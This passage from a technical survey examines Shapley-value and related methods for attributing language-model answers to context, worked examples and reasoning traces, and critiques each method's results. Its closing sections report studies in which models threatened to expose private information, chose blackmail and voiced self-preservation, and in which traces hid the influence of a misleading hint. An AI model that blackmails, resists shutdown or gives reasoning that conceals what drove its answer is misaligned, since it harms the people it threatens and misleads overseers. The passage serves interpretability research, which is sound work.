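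An exact SyntaxShap credit measures how much a word adds as the sentence is built outwards from its grammatical core, but it doesn't show which words the prediction depends on in the finished sentence.

### TokenShapley: a nearest-neighbour game

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to trace single words of an answer, such as a name or a number, to the context without running the language model on altered contexts.

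The method stores every token of the context with an embedding of the words that precede it. To explain a token in the answer, it embeds the question and the answer up to that point, then finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings. The players are the stored tokens. In the version the researchers tested, a coalition is worth 1 if its closest entry holds the same token as the one being explained, and 0 otherwise.

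For example, suppose the answer contains "220", and the three closest entries are, in order, "220", "200" and another "220". All other entries are too far away to matter.

| Entry, from closest to farthest | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| 220 | 5/6 |
| 200 | −1/6 |
| 220 | 1/3 |

The second "220" gets credit because it decides the value when it joins before the other two. The "200" gets negative credit because it can stop the second "220" from deciding the value. The structure of a nearest-neighbour game makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values without sampling. The computing time in this version is proportional to the number of context tokens, but it grows with the square of that number when several neighbours vote.

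Xiao and colleagues compared TokenShapley with ContextCite on three tasks. In KV Retrieval, the model has to find the value that belongs to a key in a long list. Natural Questions has labelled passages that contain the answer. For CNN/Daily Mail news summaries, they removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original summary fell. The first and last columns are for Llama 3.

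| Method | Altered contexts | KV Retrieval, accuracy | Natural Questions, F1 | News, fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 8 | 82.8% | 0.329 | 0.88 |
| ContextCite | 64 | 100% | 0.405 | 1.38 |
| ContextCite | 256 | | 0.412 | |
| TokenShapley | none | 100% | 0.417 | 1.01 |

F1 combines the share of selected sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that the method finds. TokenShapley matches ContextCite on the first two tasks, where the goal is to find text that contains the answer. ContextCite with 64 versions does clearly better on news, the only task that tests what the model depends on, but it has an advantage there because it trains on nearly the same measure. In the ContextCite columns, increasing the number of calls from 64 to 256 added only 0.007 to F1, so the benefit of more calls can fade quickly.

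Xiao and colleagues also tested TokenShapley on two further datasets, in which people had marked the passage that supports each key word of an answer. They report that it beat an older method, which compares the model's internal representations, by 11 to 23 percentage points. Those figures use their own rerun of the older method. Compared with the results that the older method's developers published for the same models, TokenShapley's lead is about 7 points on one dataset and 2 on the other.

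The nearest-neighbour game can give a passage too much or too little credit for the language model's answer. If the answer came from the model's training and not from the context, TokenShapley would still credit a matching passage. If the model turned "62%" into "nearly two thirds", the passage with "62%" might get no credit, because the tokens have to match. Similar wording can also lead to credit for the wrong passage. In an example about the most wins in American football, the top sentence correctly gives Tom Brady's 220 wins, but the second is about another player's former record. The credits show exactly where the context contains the token after similar words. This helps a reader check a number against its source, but it isn't evidence that the passage caused the answer.

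### MaxShapley: dividing credit among sources

Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley for search engines that write an answer from several web pages and might one day pay the publishers. A payment rule has to divide a fixed sum, so the efficiency axiom matters more here than in most applications.

The method needs only the question, the sources and the finished answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and gives each source a score from 0 to 1 for how well it supports each point. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of source $i$ for key point $j$, and $w_j$ the weight of that point. The value of a coalition is

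$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij}$$

so the best available source determines the value of each key point. By additivity, the Shapley values can be calculated for one key point at a time and then added up.

Suppose three sources score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a key point. All three provide support up to 0.3, so they split that part equally and get 0.1 each. Two of them reach 0.6, so they split the next 0.3 and get 0.15 each. The best source gets the last 0.3 alone. The credits are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Calculating them takes only sorting and simple arithmetic, so the model is needed only to produce the scores. With six sources and four key points, it makes 24 short judgements, which take fewer than 24 calls if it handles several at once.

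To test this, Patel and colleagues took 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources each, and labelled the relevant sources by hand. They compared MaxShapley with exact Shapley values for a different game, in which the model writes a new answer from each of the 64 coalitions and a judge model scores its quality. On MuSiQue, MaxShapley's agreement with the human labels was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it used 5.4% as many tokens as the exact calculation. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement. To match the exact Shapley ranking equally well, it needed seven to nine times as many on two datasets and four times as many on the third. The researchers' summary highlights a ninefold reduction in tokens, which is neither the largest nor the typical figure.

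Those exact Shapley values aren't a perfect standard, because the judge was inconsistent. Two answers stated in almost the same words that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist. The judge scored the first 0.3 and the second 1.0, and repeated these scores in all ten runs. The second answer had the same sources as the first plus an irrelevant one, so the irrelevant source's marginal contribution to that coalition would be 0.7. On two of the three datasets, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact values did.

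The two games also give credit for different things. The judge had the correct answer when a dataset provided one, so a source that led the model into a mistake would tend to lose credit. In MaxShapley, that source gains credit if it supports what the model wrote, and no source can receive negative credit.

A sum of maxima also can't represent some joint effects. If neither of two sources supports a key point alone, the pair gets no value for that point, even if the point follows from combining them. Splitting the answer into key points often avoids this problem. For example, one question is which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer held. The key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she became Chief of Protocol, so a separate source can support each one. But the credits depend on how the model splits the answer. Leaving out a step that removes redundant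 key points changed the average agreement with human labels by 0.02 to 0.13, and improved it on one dataset.

Sources that fully support the same point share its value equally. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that rewards confirmation. If a second source adds half as much as the first, two sources that both fully support a point get 0.75 each instead of 0.5. They warn that the variant could also reward copies of the same article.

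When payments are based on attribution, the parties may want to reward a source for supporting the published answer, even if the model could have written the same answer without it. But this support isn't enough to explain the model, because MaxShapley, like TokenShapley, never tests what happens when a source is missing.

### Using a cheap game to choose what to test

A faster method can still reduce the number of calls needed to study the original model if the analyst uses it only to make a shortlist. With the 50 sentences in the budget above, the analyst could take the five that the faster method scores highest, keep the other 45 in every prompt as the reference, and calculate exact Shapley values for the five. This takes 32 calls, or about five minutes with regeneration, compared with 14 hours for 100 joining orders.

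One of the 32 coalitions contains none of the five shortlisted sentences. If the model still gives its original answer, the shortlist missed something, the remaining sentences duplicate the shortlisted ones, or the model didn't need the context.

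## Attributing worked examples and reasoning traces

A person can put a worked example in a language model's prompt, or the model can write its own reasoning trace before it answers. A worked example is ordinary input, so Shapley's rule applies to its parts as it does to sentences or documents. A trace is harder to handle because the model generates it partly from the prompt and then reads it as input while writing the answer.

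### SalaMAnder: expressions in worked examples

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen et al., 2025) assigns Shapley values to the mathematical expressions in worked examples. Each prompt contains one or more solved problems, followed by a new one. For example, one solved problem about how many plates a woman owns includes the line "6 + 3 × 20 = 66". Each expression like this is a player. The words around the expressions stay in every prompt, so the reference is the solved problem without its mathematics.

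For each coalition, the model writes a new answer to the new problem. If $y$ is that answer, $L$ its length in tokens and $y^*$ the correct answer, the value is

$$v(S) = \Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(y_\ell \mid S)\Big) \cdot \mathbb{1}[y = y^*]$$

The last factor is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Xin and colleagues want the score to reflect both correctness and confidence, but the printed formula scores wrong answers above right ones. A right answer with an average log-probability of −0.2 scores −0.2, while any wrong answer scores 0. An expression that turns a wrong answer into a right one would therefore get negative credit. Xin and colleagues also describe the log-probability term as an average of logits, which can be positive, so the experiments may have used a different score.

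SalaMAnder estimates the Shapley values by stratified sampling. For each expression, it draws up to $m$ coalitions of each size from the other expressions. It averages the expression's marginal contributions within each size and then across sizes, which Shapley's formula weights equally. It also stores the value of every coalition for reuse.

In a test with eight expressions, the error was 62% for $m = 5$, 45% for 15, 12% for 25 and zero for 35, where the sample includes every coalition. With eight expressions, the setting Xin and colleagues present as a good compromise, $m = 25$, saves almost no model calls. Each expression has its own samples, which together cover about 212 of the 256 coalitions when $m$ is 5 and practically all of them when it is 25. Once the values of all the coalitions are stored, the exact calculation takes only arithmetic. The method saves calls on longer prompts.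 With 16 expressions, $m = 25$ requires at most 10,624 values, compared with 65,536 for an exact calculation.

### What the count of positive contributors predicts

Xin and colleagues average each expression's credit over many new problems, then summarize the whole prompt with one number, CoSP-0, which is the count of expressions whose average is positive. A variant, CoSP-1, subtracts the number of expressions whose average is zero or negative.

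They tested whether prompts with higher counts led to more correct answers. The datasets, GSM8K, MathQA, AQUA, MultiArith and SVAMP, all consist of math problems. There were 35 prompts with one worked example, 14 with two and 13 with four. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy for each model.

| Measure | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSP-0 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
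| CoSP-1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Number of expressions | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

CoSP-0 did best on average for all three models, but its correlations varied widely. For Qwen with one worked example, the correlation was 0.78 on MultiArith and −0.63 on AQUA. With 35 prompts, a correlation of −0.63 is very unlikely to be chance, so a higher count was associated with lower accuracy on AQUA. The results for four worked examples are less certain, since 13 prompts can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 by chance.

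CoSP-0 also tends to rise with the number of expressions, and on GSM8K with one worked example, that number predicted accuracy just as well. Both measures had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy for LLaMA 2, and for LLaMA 3 the correlations were 0.71 for the number of expressions and 0.70 for CoSP-0. The Shapley values did improve on the simple count on MultiArith, where the number of expressions had a correlation of −0.04 for Qwen.

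Xin and colleagues also offer a proof that their count rises with the model's performance, but they define performance as the sum of the expected Shapley values. By efficiency, that sum is the average gain in score from including all the expressions, which isn't the same as accuracy. In the experiments, the sum correlated only weakly with accuracy, so the proof doesn't explain why the count predicts accuracy.

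In a larger test on GSM8K, each model's four prompts ranked in the same order by CoSP-0 as by accuracy. Their CoSP-0 scores ranged from 121 to 344, although the prompts in the main experiments had at most 16 expressions. The researchers probably counted positive credits separately for each problem in this test instead of averaging the credits first.

These correlations could help someone choose a worked example, but they reveal little about how the model reasons, because the players are steps that a person wrote for a different problem. In another experiment, Xin and colleagues took the expressions with the highest and lowest scores and deleted them, replaced them with an ellipsis, or introduced errors, for example by changing "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6". Changing the high-scoring expressions usually reduced accuracy more, but even wrong arithmetic didn't always reduce it much. Some expressions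 may therefore help by showing the format of a solution, whether or not the model follows the calculation.

### Three questions about the model's own trace

Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the steps of a model's reasoning trace as players, but leave this for later work. Even if only parts of the prompt are players, the analyst still has to decide what to do with the trace when the prompt changes.

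Suppose a prompt reads: "Each box holds 12 pens. Tom buys 3 boxes. How many pens does he have? Solve it by multiplying." The model writes the trace "12 × 3 = 36" and answers "36". The players are the fact that a box holds 12 pens and the instruction to multiply. The probabilities below are invented.

| Players present | This trace | "36" after this trace | "36" after any trace |
|---|---|---|---|
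| Both | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Fact only | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Instruction only | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Without the instruction, the model often writes "12 + 12 + 12 = 36" instead, so this trace becomes less likely but the answer doesn't. Without the fact, the model can't work out the answer. If the score is log-probability, the Shapley values depend on the question.

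| Question | Score | Fact | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made the answer likely, given the trace? | $\log p(y \mid x_S, r)$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| What made the trace and answer likely together? | $\log p(r, y \mid x_S)$ | 4.62 | 1.39 |
| What would change if the model reasoned afresh? | $\log p(y \mid x_S)$ | 3.87 | 0 |

Here $r$ is the stored trace. Fresh reasoning takes every possible trace into account:

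$$p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{r'} p(r' \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, r')$$

The fact gets almost no credit when we hold the trace fixed and score only the answer, because the trace already contains "36". Concluding that the model didn't need the fact would be the self-attribution fallacy. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in work that scores neurons instead of prompt parts. Scores based on the answer token saturated in every model that wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers used these scores to choose which neurons to remove, the models' reasoning accuracy collapsed.

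Scoring the trace and answer together properly credits the fact, but it also credits the instruction for the choice of "×". This is correct when the goal is to explain the whole response. Explaining only the number 36 requires the attribution computed with fresh reasoning, which gives the instruction no credit.

The analyst can answer the first two questions in the table by scoring a fixed answer, with one pass per coalition. Studying fresh reasoning requires generating many traces for each coalition. In that case, the share of correct answers is also a better measure than its logarithm, because an answer with a probability of 0.02 may not appear in 50 runs, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

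Four papers study real traces with methods that are not Shapley methods. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) follows credit from the answer back through the trace to the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) divides the change in the score of the whole response. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) measures how each step of a fixed trace depends on the text before it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) has the model write new continuations.

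### FlashTrace: following credit through the trace

Pan and colleagues first measured how much credit a trace takes away from the prompt. They had Qwen3-8B find several items in a long text, which it did correctly both with and without a trace. They then attributed its answers using an existing method that passes credit backwards through the network. The trace reduced the prompt's share of the credit from 19% to 7%. It also changed the order of the prompt tokens, and in a ranking of those tokens alone, the share of the relevant ones that placed in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%.

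Their own method, FlashTrace, measures how much each token contributes to the model's internal representation of the answer. It then repeats the process, using the trace tokens that received credit as the new target and weighting them by that credit. Let $w^{(0)}$ be the prompt tokens' credits from the answer, $\rho_0$ the share that went to the trace, and $w^{(1)}$ the prompt tokens' credits from the trace. After one repetition, the final credits are

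$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

Suppose the prompt gets 7% of the credit at first and the trace gets 93%. If the repetition assigns 40% of the trace's credit to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.40, or about 44%. The rest goes to earlier parts of the trace, and further repetitions could pass more of it back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues stop after one repetition because they find one is usually enough.

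FlashTrace is fast because it processes the target tokens as a group. In an attention layer, each earlier token has a vector that is added to each target token with a separate weight. FlashTrace adds up these weights first, so it processes each vector once instead of once for every target token. With a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest older method took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times.

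The evidence that FlashTrace is also more faithful is mixed. In a task where the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 70% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 21% for the best older method. But on the MATH dataset, its deletion score (lower is better) was only slightly better than that of the fastest older method, at 0.348 against 0.354. The deletion test measures the probability of the trace and the answer together, while FlashTrace starts from the answer alone, so a prompt word that shaped an abandoned line of reasoning matters in the test but should get little credit from FlashTrace.

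The result for variable assignments also depends on how Liang and colleagues set up the ranking. When they repeated the comparison using only words from the body of the passage, the older method that had reached 21% in one version of the task found 83% of the relevant tokens, and FlashTrace found 72%. The older method also did better on two of the three other versions.

### DeltaTrace: splitting the change in a whole response's score

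DeltaTrace, from Liang and colleagues, explains the joint probability of a reasoning trace and its answer. It computes the log-probability of the stored response twice, once with the original prompt and once with every prompt token under study replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference among those tokens as positive and negative credits that sum to that difference.

Two runs alone don't determine how to divide the difference, so DeltaTrace works backwards through the network one operation at a time. An attention layer, for example, multiplies weights by values. Suppose one weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original run, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5. The product then rises from 0.2 to 3, an increase of 2.8.

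Changing only the weight would add 0.4, and changing only the value would add 0.8. The remaining 1.6 arises only when both change, and DeltaTrace gives half of it to each. The weight gets 1.2 and the value gets 1.6. Shapley's rule for two players gives the same result:

$$\phi_{\text{weight}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.2) \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.2) \times 5 = 1.2$$

The players in this small game are the two inputs of one multiplication, not the words of the prompt. Applying the rule at every multiplication doesn't give the words their Shapley values. Suppose the network multiplies three variables, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which is 1 when its corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent. The words are symmetric, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

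| Order of calculation | Credit of a | Credit of b | Credit of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a × b) × c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a × (b × c) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value, either order | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, the last multiplication splits the credit equally between c and the product of a and b, and a and b then share their half. The credits therefore depend on how the network arranges its calculations, even when its outputs are identical. But DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, however many tokens the prompt has. In a comparison on 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds, about as long as FlashTrace with one repetition (12.2 seconds).

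Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) deletion score on ten of the tasks. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace was on MATH, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. Results were mixed on the tasks that ask for several items from a long text.

| Items requested | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
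|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |

DeltaTrace found more of the sentences that contained the requested items than FlashTrace did, but deleting its top-ranked tokens reduced the response's score more slowly. On a second deletion measure, which also considers the size of the credits, DeltaTrace did better with two items and FlashTrace did better with four and eight. The measures needn't agree, because labels for where an item appears don't measure how much the whole response depends on each token.

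The deletion tests also favour DeltaTrace, because they replace deleted text with the same end-of-text token and score the same response that it explains. Its clear lead on MATH therefore shows that it is good at finding the parts of the prompt that affect that response's score, but not which parts would change the answer if the model generated new reasoning. In a trace of several hundred tokens, most of the score that DeltaTrace divides may come from wording that makes no difference to the answer.

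### AttriCoT: how steps depend on earlier steps

AttriCoT, from Wei and colleagues, assigns credit to the steps of the trace as well as to the prompt. It divides the prompt, trace and answer into units, such as sentences, and explains each unit that the model wrote by the units before it. If $z_j$ is 1 when unit $j$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the model for unit $t$ is

$$\text{average log-probability of unit } t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{j < t} \beta_{jt}\, z_j$$

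The researchers call this a structural causal model because it has one equation for each unit, and each equation uses only earlier units. To estimate $\beta_{jt}$, they delete one unit at a time and score all later units of the stored text in a single pass, so covering every pair takes only one pass per unit.

In this standard version, each $\beta_{jt}$ is only a leave-one-out effect, equal to the fall in the score of unit $t$ when unit $j$ is deleted. The full text and the single deletions are just enough data to determine these values, which an optional penalty would shrink. A larger version also deletes random pairs of units, so the equations can combine evidence from several deletions.

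Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five datasets that cover school mathematics, harder mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They deleted the highest-ranked earlier units and measured how far the log-probability of the later unit fell, so higher numbers are better. These are the results for GSM8K, where "DS" marks models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

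| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Masking method from *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best ranking from a prompted model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

Adding pairs doubled the number of passes but hardly improved the results. AttriCoT beat the masking method in nearly every comparison but narrowly lost with Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles. Part of its lead comes from the test, which deletes units and measures log-probability exactly as AttriCoT does. The masking method ranks units by changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which the test does not measure.

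AttriCoT's credits also suggest when models refer to the question. The average prompt unit matters most at the start of the trace, then less, then more again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check an answer they have found. But leave-one-out effects are small when text is duplicated, and traces often restate the question, so some of the early drop could come from the model reading its own copy of a fact instead of the original.

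Shapley values handle duplicates better, so Leo Gao's post *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (2023) applied them to a trace written by GPT-4. The players were the numbers in the trace, with underscores replacing absent ones, and the score was the log-probability of each later number. Gao limited the players to numbers to reduce computation. On a single example, the credit was more spread out for GPT-4 than for two older models.

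When words are the players in a Shapley calculation, the order in which they join only determines which words are visible at each stage. Every visible word keeps its place in the text. One commenter confused joining order with word order, objecting that Shapley values assume players can join in any order, while the order of words matters.

### Thought Anchors: letting the model continue

A fixed trace can't show what the model would have done without a particular step. Bogdan and colleagues measured this for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

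1. Keep the trace up to a given sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Stop just before that sentence and have the model continue 100 times. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning.
3. Compare the two distributions of final answers, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An earlier approach interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect under that approach, while sentences that make a plan or question an earlier step mattered more with new continuations.

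One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four digits for each of the five sixes, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first six is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal, and continuations from that point are much more likely to reach 19. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 doesn't reveal this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

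Scoring a fixed trace could also miss the importance of the sentence that proposed the conversion. If the full conversion stays in the text, deleting that sentence may hardly affect the later steps. The result "419,430" would probably get more credit, since later sentences use it. When the model continues freely, it can recalculate a missing result, but it may never attempt the conversion without the plan. Both findings are correct, since the rest of this trace depends on the result, and the plan determines whether the model writes a similar trace.

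Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average trace had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so continuing 100 times from every sentence would take 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens. AttriCoT would need roughly one pass per sentence and wouldn't generate any text. Computing Shapley values for the sentences of a resampled trace would take far more compute than resampling alone, because every coalition would need its own continuations.

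Another complication with new continuations is that the model may write the missing idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until the idea stays out of the trace, and only then measure the effect on the answer. They also found that editing a trace by hand can understate the effects of its sentences. In scenarios where a model could threaten to expose private information, handwritten sentences that discouraged this had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at the same point in the trace had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the threats altogether.

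### Does credit for a step show that the model used it?

A step with high credit in a fixed trace affects the model's output when the model processes that trace. But the model may not have needed to generate the step. It might have been able to give the answer without it, or to reach the answer another way.

Low credit is just as ambiguous, because a model can use a step that it doesn't need. Suppose that deleting "12 × 3 = 36" from the trace in the pen example lowers the probability of "36" only from 0.99 to 0.95, because the model can do the multiplication without writing it down. The step gets a credit of 0.04. But if the analyst changes the step to "12 × 3 = 35" and the model answers "35" in most runs, the model is clearly using the step. Testing whether the answer depends on the step's content requires changing that content, because deletion only tests whether the step is necessary.

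Gao ran a test of the latter kind on GSM8K problems that GPT-4 had solved correctly. He changed one number in the trace by up to three, discarded everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was still correct 68% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. Among problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve without a trace, the figure was 65%. The model may have ignored the altered number or corrected it. In either case, the visible calculation isn't a full account of how the model reached the answer.

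More recent work points to similar limits. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that only a small fraction of the steps in a trace had much effect on the answer, though its test is approximate and may miss some causes. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's prediction, but explicitly doesn't treat that set as the model's internal computation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that even before the model had written later steps, its internal activity contained signs of a step's importance that weren't apparent from the step's text.

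*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) assumes that a model may have worked out a step before writing it. Deleting the written step would then remove the text but not the computation behind it, so the method changes the model's parameters instead.

How to measure a step's importance also depends on the purpose of the attribution. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines importance as how much a step raises the chance of success compared with the model's average continuation. Success can mean reaching the correct answer or reaching the same answer as the original trace. Only the second meaning explains what the model did, since it counts a mistake that leads to the model's wrong answer as important even though the mistake lowers the chance of a correct one.

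The distinction between a written step and its cause matters especially when people read a trace for motives. Macar and colleagues studied traces in which four models decided to blackmail someone, some of which included sentences about self-preservation. These sentences could usually be removed within one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers conclude that the self-preservation sentences don't meaningfully drive the decision. The experiment removes only what is in the text, so an unwritten motive could still have influenced the decision.

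Another of their experiments shows how something a trace never mentions can affect the answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions, they selected a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the beginning of that trace after the same question without the hint and had the model continue. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In the model's traces overall, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, was 30% less common when there was a hint.

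The steps in such a trace would deserve their credit, since they do lead the model towards the wrong answer. But they don't reveal the hint. If the trace stayed fixed, the hint might also get little credit for the answer, because much of its influence is already in the trace. To measure the hint's whole effect, the analyst has to remove it and let the model reason again from the beginning.
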